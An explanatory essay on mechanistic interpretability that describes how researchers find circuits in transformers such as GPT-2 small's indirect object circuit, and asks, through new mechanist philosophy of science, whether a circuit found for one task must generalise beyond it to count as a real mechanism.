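# Whether a Neural Network Mechanism Found for One Task Must Hold Beyond It

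## Circuits, tasks and the disagreement over them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the network performs well, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure by recording and altering activity inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects this work to an older concept from the philosophy of science, the mechanism, which consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon.

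The candidate mechanism in a neural network is usually a circuit, a small part of the network's computation that researchers hold responsible for its behaviour on one task. They find it using a narrow set of inputs, and it often works badly on others. People disagree about what that failure means. The circuit may be a real mechanism with a narrow function, or it may be a collection of parts that don't form a unit and only happened to fit the chosen inputs.

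### What a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. These lists make up the residual stream. At first they encode only the tokens and their positions. Then, layer by layer, the network's components read from the stream and add the results of their computations back to it.

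Some of these components are attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get larger weights, and the head adds a weighted blend of information from all those positions to the stream. A head "attends to" a word when the word's position has a large weight. The other components are MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which apply a nonlinear transformation to the numbers at each position separately.

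Since every component adds to the stream, its final state is a sum:

final stream = initial encoding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The network uses the sum at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the network makes it as the next token.

This additive layout makes it natural to draw the computation as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to any later component that reads its output. Even for Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,467 edges. A circuit is a subgraph containing some of these nodes and edges. The paper treats "circuit" as an operational term, because the circuit found depends on how one draws the graph,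 selects the edges and measures success.

### How researchers find a circuit

The search for a circuit starts from a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task in this literature is a human concept with no formal specification, and that a dataset of inputs and correct answers stands in for it. The task distribution consists of the inputs in that dataset and their frequencies.

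The best-studied task is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. This early language model has 124 million parameters and, like Pythia-160m, 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (the indirect object, "Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one (the subject, "John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

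Researchers then write altered prompts that keep the form of the original prompts but lack the information the task needs. The originals contain two names, one of which appears twice, and Wang and colleagues replace these with three unrelated names. "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" is grammatical, but no name appears twice, so nothing singles out one answer.

Once researchers have both sets of prompts, they intervene on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a part's activity with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. Zero works poorly in practice, probably because later components rely on the typical activity of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues used averages over the altered prompts, computed separately for each template. Such an average removes whatever varies among those prompts, such as which name a head passes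 on, but preserves what stays constant, such as the fact that the head passes on a name. An ablated part therefore still supplies some background from the same templates as the task.

Patching is more selective. It takes three runs of the network: a clean run on an original prompt, a corrupt run on its altered partner, and a patched run that repeats one of the two with a single component's activity swapped in from the other. Putting the corrupt activity into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, since the logit difference should fall if it is. Putting the clean activity into the corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which makes the swap only along chosen connections and so separates a head's direct influence on a later component from its influence through other heads.

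The researchers then keep the parts that matter. Wang and colleagues did this by hand, working back from the output. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. Newer methods automate the search. Automatic Circuit Discovery tests one edge at a time and discards any edge whose replacement changes the result by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, which is much faster but less exact. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers usually average each edge's score over the whole dataset and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovers a target share of the network's performance, generally 80% or more.

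Last, the researchers run the circuit alone, which means ablating everything outside it and measuring what the remainder does on the task.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads and ascribed to it an algorithm that takes three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
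3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They sorted the heads into seven types. In the table, "S" stands for the subject, here "John".

| Head type | What it attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From the word after the first "John", back to that "John" | Marks the position as one that follows "John" |
| Duplicate token | From the second "John", back to the first | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
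| Induction | From the second "John", back to the word after the first | The same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | From the last word, back to the second "John" | Changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | From the last word, back to the names, chiefly "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | The same names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
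| Backup name mover | Varies from head to head | Takes over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

Wang and colleagues had other evidence for these roles besides a drop in score. The three name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention moved back towards the first "John".

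The three steps simplify what the S-inhibition heads do. These heads pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect. "Remove the repeated name" is a fair summary of the outcome on these templates, but much of the effect comes from directing attention away from a position in the sentence.

The 26 heads are 18% of the network's 144 heads, or 1.1% if each head is counted separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues do. The MLP blocks were never candidates for removal, so all of them are still in place when the circuit runs "alone". Ablating any one MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of these later blocks together left the network unable to do the task.

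### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit running alone matches the whole network on the same inputs. In its simplest form it is a ratio:

faithfulness = circuit's average logit difference / network's average logit difference

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, retested the indirect object circuit on prompts of the original kind. The circuit scored 3.119 and the full network scored 3.484, a ratio of 0.895. Wang and colleagues had instead reported the difference between the two scores, which was 0.46 with a network score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the network's performance.

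The ideal value is 1, because a higher value means that the circuit outscores the network it is supposed to explain. Rai and colleagues use a variant that first subtracts a baseline, the score of the network with every component ablated, from both scores. If the circuit scores 3, the network 4 and the baseline is 2, the plain ratio is 0.75 and the corrected ratio is 0.5. A circuit that scores below the baseline gets a negative corrected ratio.

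*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed, in a case study of the indirect object circuit, that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to how researchers ablate the rest of the network, for instance whether they ablate whole components or single edges. The score is also an average, so a good score can hide individual prompts on which the circuit and the network behave differently.

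High faithfulness shows at most that a circuit is sufficient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts a circuit as necessary if removing it degrades performance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. The researchers responded with a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the network to keep similar scores when both lose the same heads. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps between the two scores as large as 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score. So even on its own templates, the circuit is a good but partial account of what the network does.

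### Inputs from outside the task distribution

In all the prompts used to obtain these figures, every name is a single token, the subject occurs twice and the indirect object once, and one person gives something to another. Inputs unlike those in the task distribution are called off-distribution. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image recognition, in which a circuit found on photographs of crocodiles on land may do poorly on crocodiles in water or in cartoons.

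The boundary of a language task is harder to define. Adding the sentence "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink leaves the task unchanged as described in plain English, but the prompt no longer fits the distribution set by the 15 templates. The three-step algorithm cannot solve it because both names now occur twice, yet GPT-2 small still gets most such prompts right, and so does the circuit alone. Subtler differences can matter too. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small's circuits depend heavily on the order of the names.

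*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes drawing a general conclusion from a single distribution in its checklist of common patterns of overclaiming. Researchers on any side of the debate can accept that warning. They disagree about what they have found once they know where a circuit stops working.

On the task-relative view, a circuit can be a real mechanism for its task regardless of what it does outside that task. The view builds on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls a consequential truism, that all mechanisms are mechanisms of some phenomenon. Whether a part belongs to the mechanism then depends on whether it is relevant to that phenomenon, and the circuit's failure on other inputs concerns a different phenomenon.

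Under the projection requirement, a genuine unit of computation must hold beyond the phenomenon for which researchers identified it. Its proponents expect a mechanism to support predictions about new cases, and they suspect that a circuit that cannot do so is an arbitrary collection of parts. Anani and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they ask whether circuits that fail off-distribution capture a concept or only the peculiarities of a dataset.

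## Mechanisms defined by the phenomenon they explain

The task-relative view takes its main premise from the new mechanists, a group of philosophers who since the 1990s have studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain things. A physiologist who explains how a muscle contracts usually describes its parts, what they do and how they are arranged. Such explanations rarely cite a law of nature, although earlier philosophers of science had mostly treated an explanation as an argument with a law among its premises. The new mechanists set out to say what a description of parts, activities and arrangement has to get right.

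### Glennan's law

The central claim, that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, goes back to the biologist Stuart Kauffman in 1971. Philosophers now often call it Glennan's law, after Stuart Glennan, who wrote in 1996 that one "cannot even identify a mechanism without saying what it is that the mechanism does". In the same passage, quoted in *Mechanist Explanation*, Glennan added that the boundaries of the system, its division into parts and the interactions that matter all depend on the behaviour being explained. A complex system that does several things therefore has several mechanisms.

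One of Glennan's examples is the float valve in a water tank. The phenomenon is the height of the water. Rising water lifts a float, which moves a lever that shuts off the supply. The tank, water, float, lever and valve all belong to the mechanism, but the colour of the tank does not, because it makes no difference to the height of the water.

In 1996 Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts interacting according to causal laws. In 2002 he replaced the laws with more modest generalisations, because "law" suggests something universal and necessary, whereas a mechanism may depend on a generalisation as limited as "scissors cut paper". Other philosophers proposed rival definitions, some requiring that a mechanism work regularly and some that it serve a function. Many have since settled on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the minimal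 definition, which requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition drops the function requirement, and drops regularity to include mechanisms that work only once, but it still defines a mechanism as one "for a phenomenon".

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich use *C. elegans*, a roundworm whose neurons and connections biologists have fully mapped, to illustrate that a mechanism is defined by the phenomenon it explains. If you touch the worm on the head, it backs up. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and motor neurons drive the muscles. That is the mechanism for backing up when touched. There is no mechanism of the worm as such, or of its nervous system, because neither phrase describes something the worm does.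 They add that a stopped clock has parts only in the sense that we can imagine it running and ask which pieces contribute.

A mechanism's boundary also need not match the boundary of any object. Riverbank erosion has a mechanism, though no single object contains it. Likewise, the indirect object circuit can be a mechanism even though its 26 heads are scattered through the network among heads with other functions.

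### One organ in two mechanisms

The kidney helps keep the concentration of the blood steady and helps regulate blood pressure. These two phenomena have different mechanisms, even though both involve the same organ.

When a person loses water by sweating, the blood becomes more concentrated. Cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, detect the change, and the pituitary gland releases the hormone vasopressin. Vasopressin causes cells lining the kidney's collecting ducts, where urine takes its final form, to put water channels into their membranes. More water then returns to the blood, and its concentration falls.

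A different chain of events raises blood pressure when it drops. Cells in the walls of small arteries inside the kidney release an enzyme called renin, which starts a series of reactions that produce angiotensin II. Angiotensin II narrows the blood vessels and makes the adrenal glands release another hormone, aldosterone, which causes the collecting ducts to take back more sodium. Water follows the sodium, which increases the volume of blood and raises the pressure.

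The cells that release renin are central to this account of blood pressure and have no place in the account of concentration. The duct cells appear in both accounts, moving water through one kind of channel to concentrate urine and sodium through another to regulate blood pressure. People whose ducts don't respond to vasopressin pass many litres of dilute urine a day, yet their blood pressure can be normal as long as they drink enough. No physiologist would withdraw the account of vasopressin and the water channels because it doesn't explain how the body responds to a fall in pressure.

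The physiologist chooses which of the two phenomena to study, but that choice doesn't affect whether renin contributes to blood pressure. The view that the choice depends on human interests and the answer doesn't is called perspectival realism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as something like the default view among new mechanists. They differ over how much depends on the world rather than on scientists. Glennan stresses the constraints that experiments impose on scientists' choices. William Bechtel gives more weight to scientists' interests and cognitive capacities, so he is more cautious about calling mechanisms real.

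The choice of phenomenon has the same effect inside a transformer. Suppose that a component adds 2 to the logit of every name in the prompt and does nothing else. It helps to explain why the network predicts a name at all, as opposed to "the" or "him". But it contributes nothing to the logit difference between the two names, because the increases cancel:

(logit of "Mary" + 2) − (logit of "John" + 2) = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

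A researcher who measured only the logit of "Mary" would include this component in the circuit, while one who measured the logit difference would leave it out. Both could be right, even if they used exactly the same prompts.

### Testing whether a part belongs

New mechanists call the relation between a mechanism and its parts constitutive relevance. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, describe how it follows from Glennan's law: a mechanism contains only what is relevant to its phenomenon, so how one characterises the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. Most new mechanists hold that this relation is not causal, because a cause must be distinct from its effect and a part is not distinct from the whole it helps make up.

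That leaves the practical question of how anyone could find out which parts are relevant. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test in 2007 that he called mutual manipulability. Three conditions together are enough to show that a part is relevant:

1. The candidate is a part of the system.
2. In the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to what the part does changes what the whole does.
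3. In those conditions, some change to what the whole does changes what the part does.

A standard example is a rat learning the position of a platform hidden underwater in a pool. Damaging the hippocampus, a brain structure, makes the rat worse at finding the platform, and setting the rat to search for the platform changes activity in the hippocampus. Both effects are required. Changes in blood flow accompany many mental tasks, but Craver excludes them because altering blood flow does not alter performance in the required way. A rat also needs a working liver to find the platform, but its liver works much the same whether or not the rat is searching.

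The test's third condition drew objections because Craver wanted the experimenter's changes to be ideal interventions, which affect one thing directly and everything else only through it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, repeat an objection they and others had raised earlier, that nobody can intervene in this way on a whole with respect to its parts. The rat's navigating partly consists of activity in its hippocampus, so whatever changes the navigating also directly changes some of its components. Other critics found the first condition circular because it requires the candidate to lie inside the system, but the mechanism's boundaries were supposed to come from facts about relevance.

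Craver and colleagues responded by redescribing the phenomenon as an input, an output and the chain of events between them, rather than as a whole that sits above its parts. A part is then relevant if it lies on a causal path from the input to the output. Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014) had already defended a similar idea. Craver and colleagues' new test has four conditions, and patching experiments on transformers match them closely.

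| Condition | For the worm | For a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Start the input and suppress the part: the output changes | Touch the head while silencing the touch neurons; the worm fails to back up | Run the original prompt with a head's activity from the altered prompt; the logit difference falls |
| Stimulate the part: the output appears | Stimulate the touch neurons without touching the worm; it backs up | Run the altered prompt with the head's activity from the original; the logit difference rises |
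| Start the input and observe the output: the part is active | Touch the head and record from the neurons as the worm backs up | Run the original prompt and record the head's attention while the network favours "Mary" |
| The activity in these experiments matches in kind and amount | Stimulate the neurons about as strongly as a touch does | Copy the head's activity from a real run, without amplifying it |

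Meeting all four conditions is enough to show that a part is relevant, but a relevant part may not meet them all. Craver and colleagues again use the kidneys as an example. Either kidney can keep the blood's concentration steady alone, so removing one doesn't affect the output, even though both are relevant. Similarly, when researchers ablate the name movers in the indirect object circuit, the backup heads take over.

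This matters because searching for a circuit mostly involves discarding parts. An automated method may discard an edge as irrelevant because replacing its activity barely changed the score. Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver and colleagues' new test provides no way to establish irrelevance, so it cannot separate a mechanism from the rest of the system. Their objection seems right. The example of the two kidneys shows how inferring irrelevance from a small effect can go wrong.

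Baumgartner and Casini also object that the new account turns constitutive explanation into ordinary causal explanation, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* likewise argues that only causal mediation is left. This is a serious loss for a philosopher who wanted a special relation between wholes and parts, but it matters little to the task-relative view. A circuit is already a set of causal paths from a prompt to a logit, and the view requires only that there be a fact about which paths contribute.

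### The argument for the task-relative view

With these ideas in place, the argument that a narrow circuit can be a real mechanism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon.
2. The phenomenon for a circuit is the network's behaviour on a task distribution.
3. Whether a part belongs to the mechanism depends on its relevance to that phenomenon.
4. So the circuit's failure on inputs outside the task distribution does not count against its being a mechanism.

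The kidney example makes this argument appealing. If vasopressin's water channels can form part of a real mechanism without explaining the response to low blood pressure, then the indirect object circuit can be real without explaining how GPT-2 small does arithmetic. But the conclusion also applies to sentences with indirect objects that happen not to fit the 15 templates. The kidney example is less helpful there because it involves two obviously different bodily functions.

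### Whether every mechanism is for something

Glennan's law is less of a truism than it looks, because philosophers use "mechanism" in more than one sense. Ioannidis and Psillos, in *Mechanisms, counterfactuals and laws*, distinguish a mechanism for a behaviour from the mechanism of a causal process. We identify a mechanism for cell division by what it does. The mechanism of a causal process is whatever connects a cause to its effect, and it need not be for any particular behaviour. On Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe's theory, for example, a process is causal if it involves an object that possesses a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. A moving particle meets this condition whether or not it contributes to any behaviour that interests us.

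Glennan's account combines the two senses, but Ioannidis and Psillos point out that neither implies the other. Someone who wants a circuit to hold beyond its task could therefore accept that Glennan's law applies to mechanisms for a behaviour, but reply that they were asking about the causal process. An attention head runs on every text the network receives, including texts without any names. One can reasonably ask what process the head carries out and whether that process stays the same across texts, and Glennan's law does not settle these questions.

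Still, the first premise is true of circuits as researchers find them. Without a task and a score, they would have no reason to include these 26 heads in the circuit rather than others.

### Whether the phenomenon settles the parts

Craver's original test already contains most of the third premise. It covers what happens "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", so a part that makes a difference in those conditions is relevant regardless of what it does in others. A critic can accept this and still doubt that naming a phenomenon is enough to determine what its mechanism contains.

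On a strong reading of Glennan's law, the phenomenon is enough to identify the mechanism. On a weak reading, scientists also need a way to divide the system into parts, and what they learn about the parts may lead them to redescribe the phenomenon. The weak reading is closer to how scientists work, but it is incomplete because philosophers have not agreed on what can count as a part. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls the new mechanists' standard for parts a promissory note.

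Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, criticise what they call local hierarchy realism, a position close to the strong reading. It holds that once someone has specified a phenomenon, there is a single correct way to divide its mechanism into components, those components into smaller ones, and so on. They agree that we need a function before we can divide anything up. We could divide a grandfather clock into gears, chains and weights, but equally into left and right halves, or into wood and metal. The gears stand out because we take the clock to be for telling the time, and they would not if we used it as a doorstop. But Dewhurst and Isaac deny that a single function always yields a single hierarchy.

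In their counterexample, the phenomenon is the firing of one neuron, B, as part of a computation. Another neuron, A, can make B fire by releasing chemicals across a synapse. New mechanists generally hold that things interact causally only if they are on the same level, so A and B are on the same level. But A also belongs to a group of neurons that together generate an electromagnetic field, and the field can influence B's firing too, which is called ephaptic coupling. The field is then on the same level as B, and A is a level below because it is one of the field's components. Both influences can operate at once on the same neurons, and when they do, no single arrangement into levels is correct.

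Neuroscientists still dispute how much ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain. Dewhurst and Isaac cite an experiment in which researchers severed hippocampal tissue to rule out synaptic transmission, and slow waves of activity still spread through it. They concede that their example would fail if the effect occurred only in disease, because the electric field would then not contribute to the function they started from.

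Even if the example succeeds, it has limited force against the argument about circuits. Neuron A is relevant to B's firing in both hierarchies, which differ only in the level they assign to A. The third premise requires facts about relevance, not a unique hierarchy. But a defender of the task-relative view should accept that one task may have several equally good circuits, depending on whether researchers divide the network into heads, single neurons or something else. They should therefore not assume that the prompts determine a single mechanism for the task.

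### Whether a set of prompts is a phenomenon

The second premise is the weakest. It identifies a circuit's phenomenon with the network's behaviour on a task distribution, but the phenomenon also depends on the score and on the altered prompts used for comparison. The same prompts yield one phenomenon if researchers measure the logit of "Mary" and another if they measure the logit difference. And because the altered prompts also contain names, comparing against them tends to hide whatever parts of the network make it predict a name.

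Philosophers disagree about what a phenomenon is. Kaiser and Krickel propose that it is an object engaged in some process, event or state, such as a muscle fibre contracting. They reject the views that it is a relation between inputs and outputs, an end state, a disposition or a bare behaviour. Craver and colleagues later adopted the first of these rejected views, that a phenomenon is a relation between inputs and outputs. A network can fit either account, since GPT-2 small completing a sentence is both an object engaged in a process and a case of an input leading to an output.

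A list of prompts satisfies neither. A relation between inputs and outputs covers a range of possible inputs, including many that nobody has tried. Baumgartner and Casini stress that tapping the worm on the head does not change this relation. To do that, one would have to change how the worm responds to taps, for instance by rewiring its brain. A list of prompts with the network's answers is a sample from such a relation, and different relations can agree on the whole sample. The indirect object prompts, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

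- The network completes these 15 templates with the name that occurs once.
- The network completes any text with the name that occurs once.
- The network completes sentences about giving with the name of the recipient.

The three descriptions differ on the prompt with "Mary was happy" added. The first does not cover it, the second makes no prediction, and the third predicts "Mary", which GPT-2 small usually favours. The network's behaviour therefore extends beyond the templates, and a researcher who learned this would have good reason to redescribe that behaviour.

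Whether a failure happens "elsewhere" therefore depends on how researchers describe the phenomenon, and the prompts alone do not determine that description. If the phenomenon is the network's behaviour on 15 templates, every other sentence lies outside it. But if researchers claim to have found the circuit for identifying indirect objects, a new sentence with an indirect object falls within their claim, and a failure on it counts against the claim.

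Scientists often get the phenomenon wrong at first, and change their view of what they are trying to explain as they learn how the system works. Bechtel and Robert Richardson called this "reconstituting the phenomenon" in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. In a famous case from the study of memory, the patient known as H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events after an operation in 1953 removed parts of both temporal lobes. He could still learn to trace a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, and improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. This gave psychologists, who had been looking for the basis of memory, reason to think that memory was more than one phenomenon.

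Something similar may be true of the indirect object task. The circuits that Franco and colleagues traced vary with the order of the names, so a dataset with both orders mixes two phenomena, or at least two ways of producing the same one. A circuit based on average scores may describe neither accurately. The evidence for this came from looking inside the network, and the prompts alone would not have revealed it.

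A system's history may further restrict the choice of phenomenon. Garson argues in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that a mechanism, in the sense common in biology, has a proper function because of its past. Garson imagines an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. The copy's heart would pump blood, but on this view it would have no mechanism for pumping, because it has the wrong history. For a language model, the relevant history is presumably its training. GPT-2 small learned to predict the next word in a huge variety of web pages, and nobody trained it on the 15 templates, so its name movers probably have a broader function than the researchers' task. Few new mechanists require such a history, and the minimal definition doesn't mention one, so this is an objection only for people who already share Garson's view.

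A defender of the task-relative view can always describe the phenomenon as narrowly as possible, as the model's behaviour on the templates, which is real. But then the claim about the mechanism is just as narrow, and "the circuit for identifying indirect objects" is the wrong name for it. The defender also has to settle on the description before testing the circuit on new sentences. If a researcher changed the description after each failure to exclude that failure, no result could contradict the claim. Bechtel and Richardson describe a different kind of revision, which responds to evidence that the system does something other than what people had thought.

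If researchers fix their description of the phenomenon in advance, a circuit's failures outside that phenomenon do not refute the claim that the circuit's parts produce the behaviour within it. Showing that the circuit is a mechanism still requires evidence from the task itself. The failures may also be the first sign that the researchers have misdescribed the phenomenon or misunderstood what one of the parts does.

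### Philosophers on neural networks

Several philosophers have applied the new mechanism to neural networks, and they accept different parts of this argument. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), comes closest to the first premise, starting from the idea that we identify mechanisms partly by the phenomena they produce. Rabiza says researchers should then explain a network by dividing it into parts, matching each part to an operation, and where possible putting the parts back together in a model. Rabiza's example is an image classifier, which he traces from the input image, through filters that pick out edges and then more complex shapes, to the output probabilities.

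Some of Rabiza's other claims are harder to reconcile with a purely task-relative view. He says the classifier runs through this sequence in a regular way, which he considers characteristic of genuine mechanisms, although the minimal definition does not require regularity. He also expects mechanistic explanations to help us predict and control AI systems, and a circuit that works only on the prompts used to find it would be of limited use for that.

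Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that we should study complex AI systems much as we study living organisms, by working out their functional organisation. According to Rabiza, they propose looking for "epistemically relevant elements", which are robust patterns that sustain the system's behaviour and help to explain it. Single neurons often don't qualify. Their proposal covers which parts to look for and how to coordinate the search. It does not imply that a mechanism's failure on other inputs is irrelevant, and the word "robust" might suggest that such a failure matters.

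Williams and colleagues argue against what they call the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network has a single natural division into parts whatever one wants to explain. Their main example is sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a model's activity down into simpler features. A single feature found with one choice of settings may split into several finer ones with another. Many researchers see this splitting as a problem because they assume that one of the analyses must be the true one. Williams and colleagues instead favour explanatory pluralism, the view that different models suit different aims. For example, a division that helps to control a network's outputs need not be the best one for detecting deception.

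Pluralism supports the idea that a circuit can be good for one purpose without being good for all. Not every circuit is acceptable, though, because Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across different research contexts. They also urge researchers to study edge cases and patterns of failure, since an algorithm's mistakes often help identify it. On that advice, a researcher whose circuit failed on new sentences should examine how it failed, even if the sentences lay outside the original task.

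## Whether a mechanism must work more than once

Rabiza and others treat regular operation as a mark of genuine mechanisms. The new mechanists have long disagreed about how much repetition the concept requires. The answer matters for circuits because, if a mechanism had to be regular by definition, critics of narrow circuits could argue that a circuit that stops working on new sentences isn't regular and therefore isn't a mechanism.

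The dispute goes back to a definition that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published in 2000. They described mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce "regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. By regular they meant that mechanisms work "always or for the most part in the same way under the same conditions". That allows for occasional failures, but it seems to exclude anything that usually fails.

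### A mechanism that usually fails

Nerve cells signal to each other with chemicals called neurotransmitters. When an electrical impulse reaches the end of one cell, it opens channels in the membrane that let calcium in. The calcium makes small sacs of neurotransmitter fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. Machamer, Darden and Craver used this sequence as an example of a mechanism. Biology textbooks use it to explain neurotransmitter release, even though most impulses don't release any neurotransmitter.

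Bogen (2005) argued in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* that producing an effect is different from producing it regularly. When an impulse releases neurotransmitter, the calcium caused that release, even if many other impulses failed. A defender of regularity could reply that a full enough description of the conditions would separate the successes from the failures and reveal a strict regularity. *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, by Krickel, quotes Bogen's answer that this is "an article of faith". Nobody has enough evidence to rule out causes that operate irregularly. Krickel adds that scientists accept the calcium explanation without knowing what causes the failures, so their acceptance can't depend on a hidden regularity.

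### A mechanism that works once

Neurotransmitter release still succeeds an enormous number of times. Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, went further and argued that a mechanism may work only once. His example is the death of the literary critic Roland Barthes in 1980. A laundry truck hit Barthes as he crossed a Paris street on his walk home from lunch with François Mitterrand. He would have lived if he had left lunch a minute later.

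Glennan calls the cause of this death an ephemeral mechanism, which is a collection of interacting parts that meets three conditions:

1. General statements describe how the parts interact, by relating a change in one part to a change in another.
2. Chance or outside factors may have brought the parts together.
3. The arrangement of the parts is short-lived and unstable, and is not one of many instances of a type.

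So the arrangement is unique, but it consists of interactions that also occur elsewhere. The truck injured Barthes because it was solid and had a lot of momentum, and the name of the laundry on its side made no difference. We know this from other collisions between heavy vehicles and people.

Glennan also accepts that how ephemeral a mechanism is depends partly on how finely one describes the outcome. A laundry truck killing a guest of Mitterrand's happened once, but the same death is also a case of a driver killing a pedestrian, which happens every year, and a road engineer could study such deaths as a recurring phenomenon.

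The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites cases of both kinds to explain why the minimal definition of a mechanism doesn't require regularity. Most new mechanists now use the word this way, but a science may not be able to do much with a mechanism that never recurs.

### Reasons to require regularity

Andersen (2011), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, kept the requirement that a mechanism be regular but loosened it. On Andersen's account, researchers can look for regularity in how often the trigger occurs, how reliably it sets the mechanism going, how stable the links between the parts are, and how reliably the mechanism then produces the phenomenon. A mechanism that usually fails can still count as regular if researchers can identify what interfered whenever it failed, or if it succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases, even a low one.

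Andersen argues that mechanisms must be regular because regularity helps scientists distinguish a mechanism from the other causal processes around it and supports the general statements that scientific explanations rely on. *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities* adds that mechanisms are an alternative to laws of nature, not to regularities. A physiologist who stops looking for laws, for example, still needs to explain something that happens repeatedly.

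Andersen's *A field guide to mechanisms*, a survey of how philosophers use the word, replies to Glennan. It distinguishes a recurring pattern that scientists investigate from a broader sense in which any causal chain is a mechanism, even one that could only occur once. Barthes's death has a mechanism in the broader sense. But philosophers who adopt that sense give up much of what made the concept useful for describing science. Nobody can run repeated experiments on a one-off chain of events, so the usual strategies for discovering mechanisms don't apply to it. An explanation of such a chain also doesn't cover any other case.

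DesAutels (2011), in *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, rejects both the view that mechanisms must be fully regular and the view that they need no regularity. On the first view, too few processes would qualify as mechanisms for the concept to be interesting, and on the second, knowing a mechanism would not help people predict or intervene. DesAutels therefore proposes a stochastic characterisation, on which a mechanism can produce its outcome with some probability.

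These are good reasons for scientists to prefer mechanisms that recur, but weaker reasons to deny that a one-off causal chain is a mechanism, since a mechanism can exist without being very useful to science.

### Types and tokens

Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity that Andersen points out. "The mechanism of neurotransmitter release" may refer to a type, which has many instances, or to a token, which is a single instance, such as the events at one synapse a moment ago. Bogen's point about production holds for a token, as in the claim that this calcium caused this release. A claim about the type is about how release happens in general, and one success is not enough to support it.

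Krickel asks what makes a claim about a type of mechanism true if most of its instances fail. Andersen's criterion of a consistent percentage doesn't seem to work even for neurotransmitter release, because the probability of release varies between nerve endings and changes over time. The criterion also needs a minimum, since a process that never succeeds explains nothing, but any minimum above 0% looks arbitrary. And if a mechanism produces an outcome 5% of the time, it is unclear why it should explain that outcome rather than whatever happens in the other 95% of cases.

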